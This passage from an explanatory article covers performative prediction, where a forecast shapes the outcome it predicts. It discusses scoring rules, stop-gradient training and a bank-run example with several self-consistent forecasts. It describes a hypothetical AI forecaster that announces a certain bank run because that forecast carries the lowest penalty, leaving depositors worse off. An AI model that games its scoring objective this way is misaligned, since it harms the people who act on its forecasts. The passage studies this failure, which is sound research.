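If G(p) is the exponential function e^(Kp), the right-hand side is r′(p)/K, which shrinks as K grows. In the example, with K = 50, the forecaster announces 0.62 and the proposal passes with probability 0.61. But the possible payments vary enormously in size. With more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no choice of rule can make their bounds on the error arbitrarily small.

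How a system learns can matter as much as how it is scored. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers training that moves a forecast towards what happened but ignores the forecast's influence on that outcome. In the example, a forecast of 0.5 is followed by success 55 per cent of the time, so training raises it, while a forecast of 0.7 is followed by success 65 per cent of the time, so training lowers it. The forecast settles at 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets and several other learning methods also end at or near self-consistent forecasts.

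### When several forecasts would come true

Even a forecaster who is always honest may have a choice of true forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability is then

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This curve crosses the diagonal three times, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Here are the expected penalties under the rule used above:

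| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The bank will probably survive if the newspaper announces 0.1 and probably suffer a run if it announces 0.9. Both forecasts are true and have the same penalty, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the one that keeps the bank open. A system that minimised its penalty would announce that a run is certain, because that forecast has the lowest penalty, and depositors would be worse off than under either of the other two.

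If the newspaper instead adjusts its forecast to match what happened last time, any first forecast below 0.6 leads down to 0.1, and any above 0.6 leads up to 0.9. The designer of the scoring rule can also influence which forecast is chosen, because the expected score at a self-consistent forecast is G(p). A steeply rising exponential G favours 0.9, and a steeply falling one favours 0.1.

The same thing can happen when no one intends to influence events. The blog post *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a powerful AI system how a hiring decision or a line of research will turn out, then act on the answer. To be accurate, the system must give an answer that will still be true after they act on it. If there are several such answers, whatever leads the system to choose one also influences what the researchers do. The predictor similarly influences the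 conformist in front of Newcomb's glass boxes, who will act as predicted whether or not it puts in the million.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that people could try to use a self-consistent forecaster only when exactly one forecast is self-consistent and it leads to a result they want. But to know that both conditions hold, people would already have to know a lot about how everyone will react.
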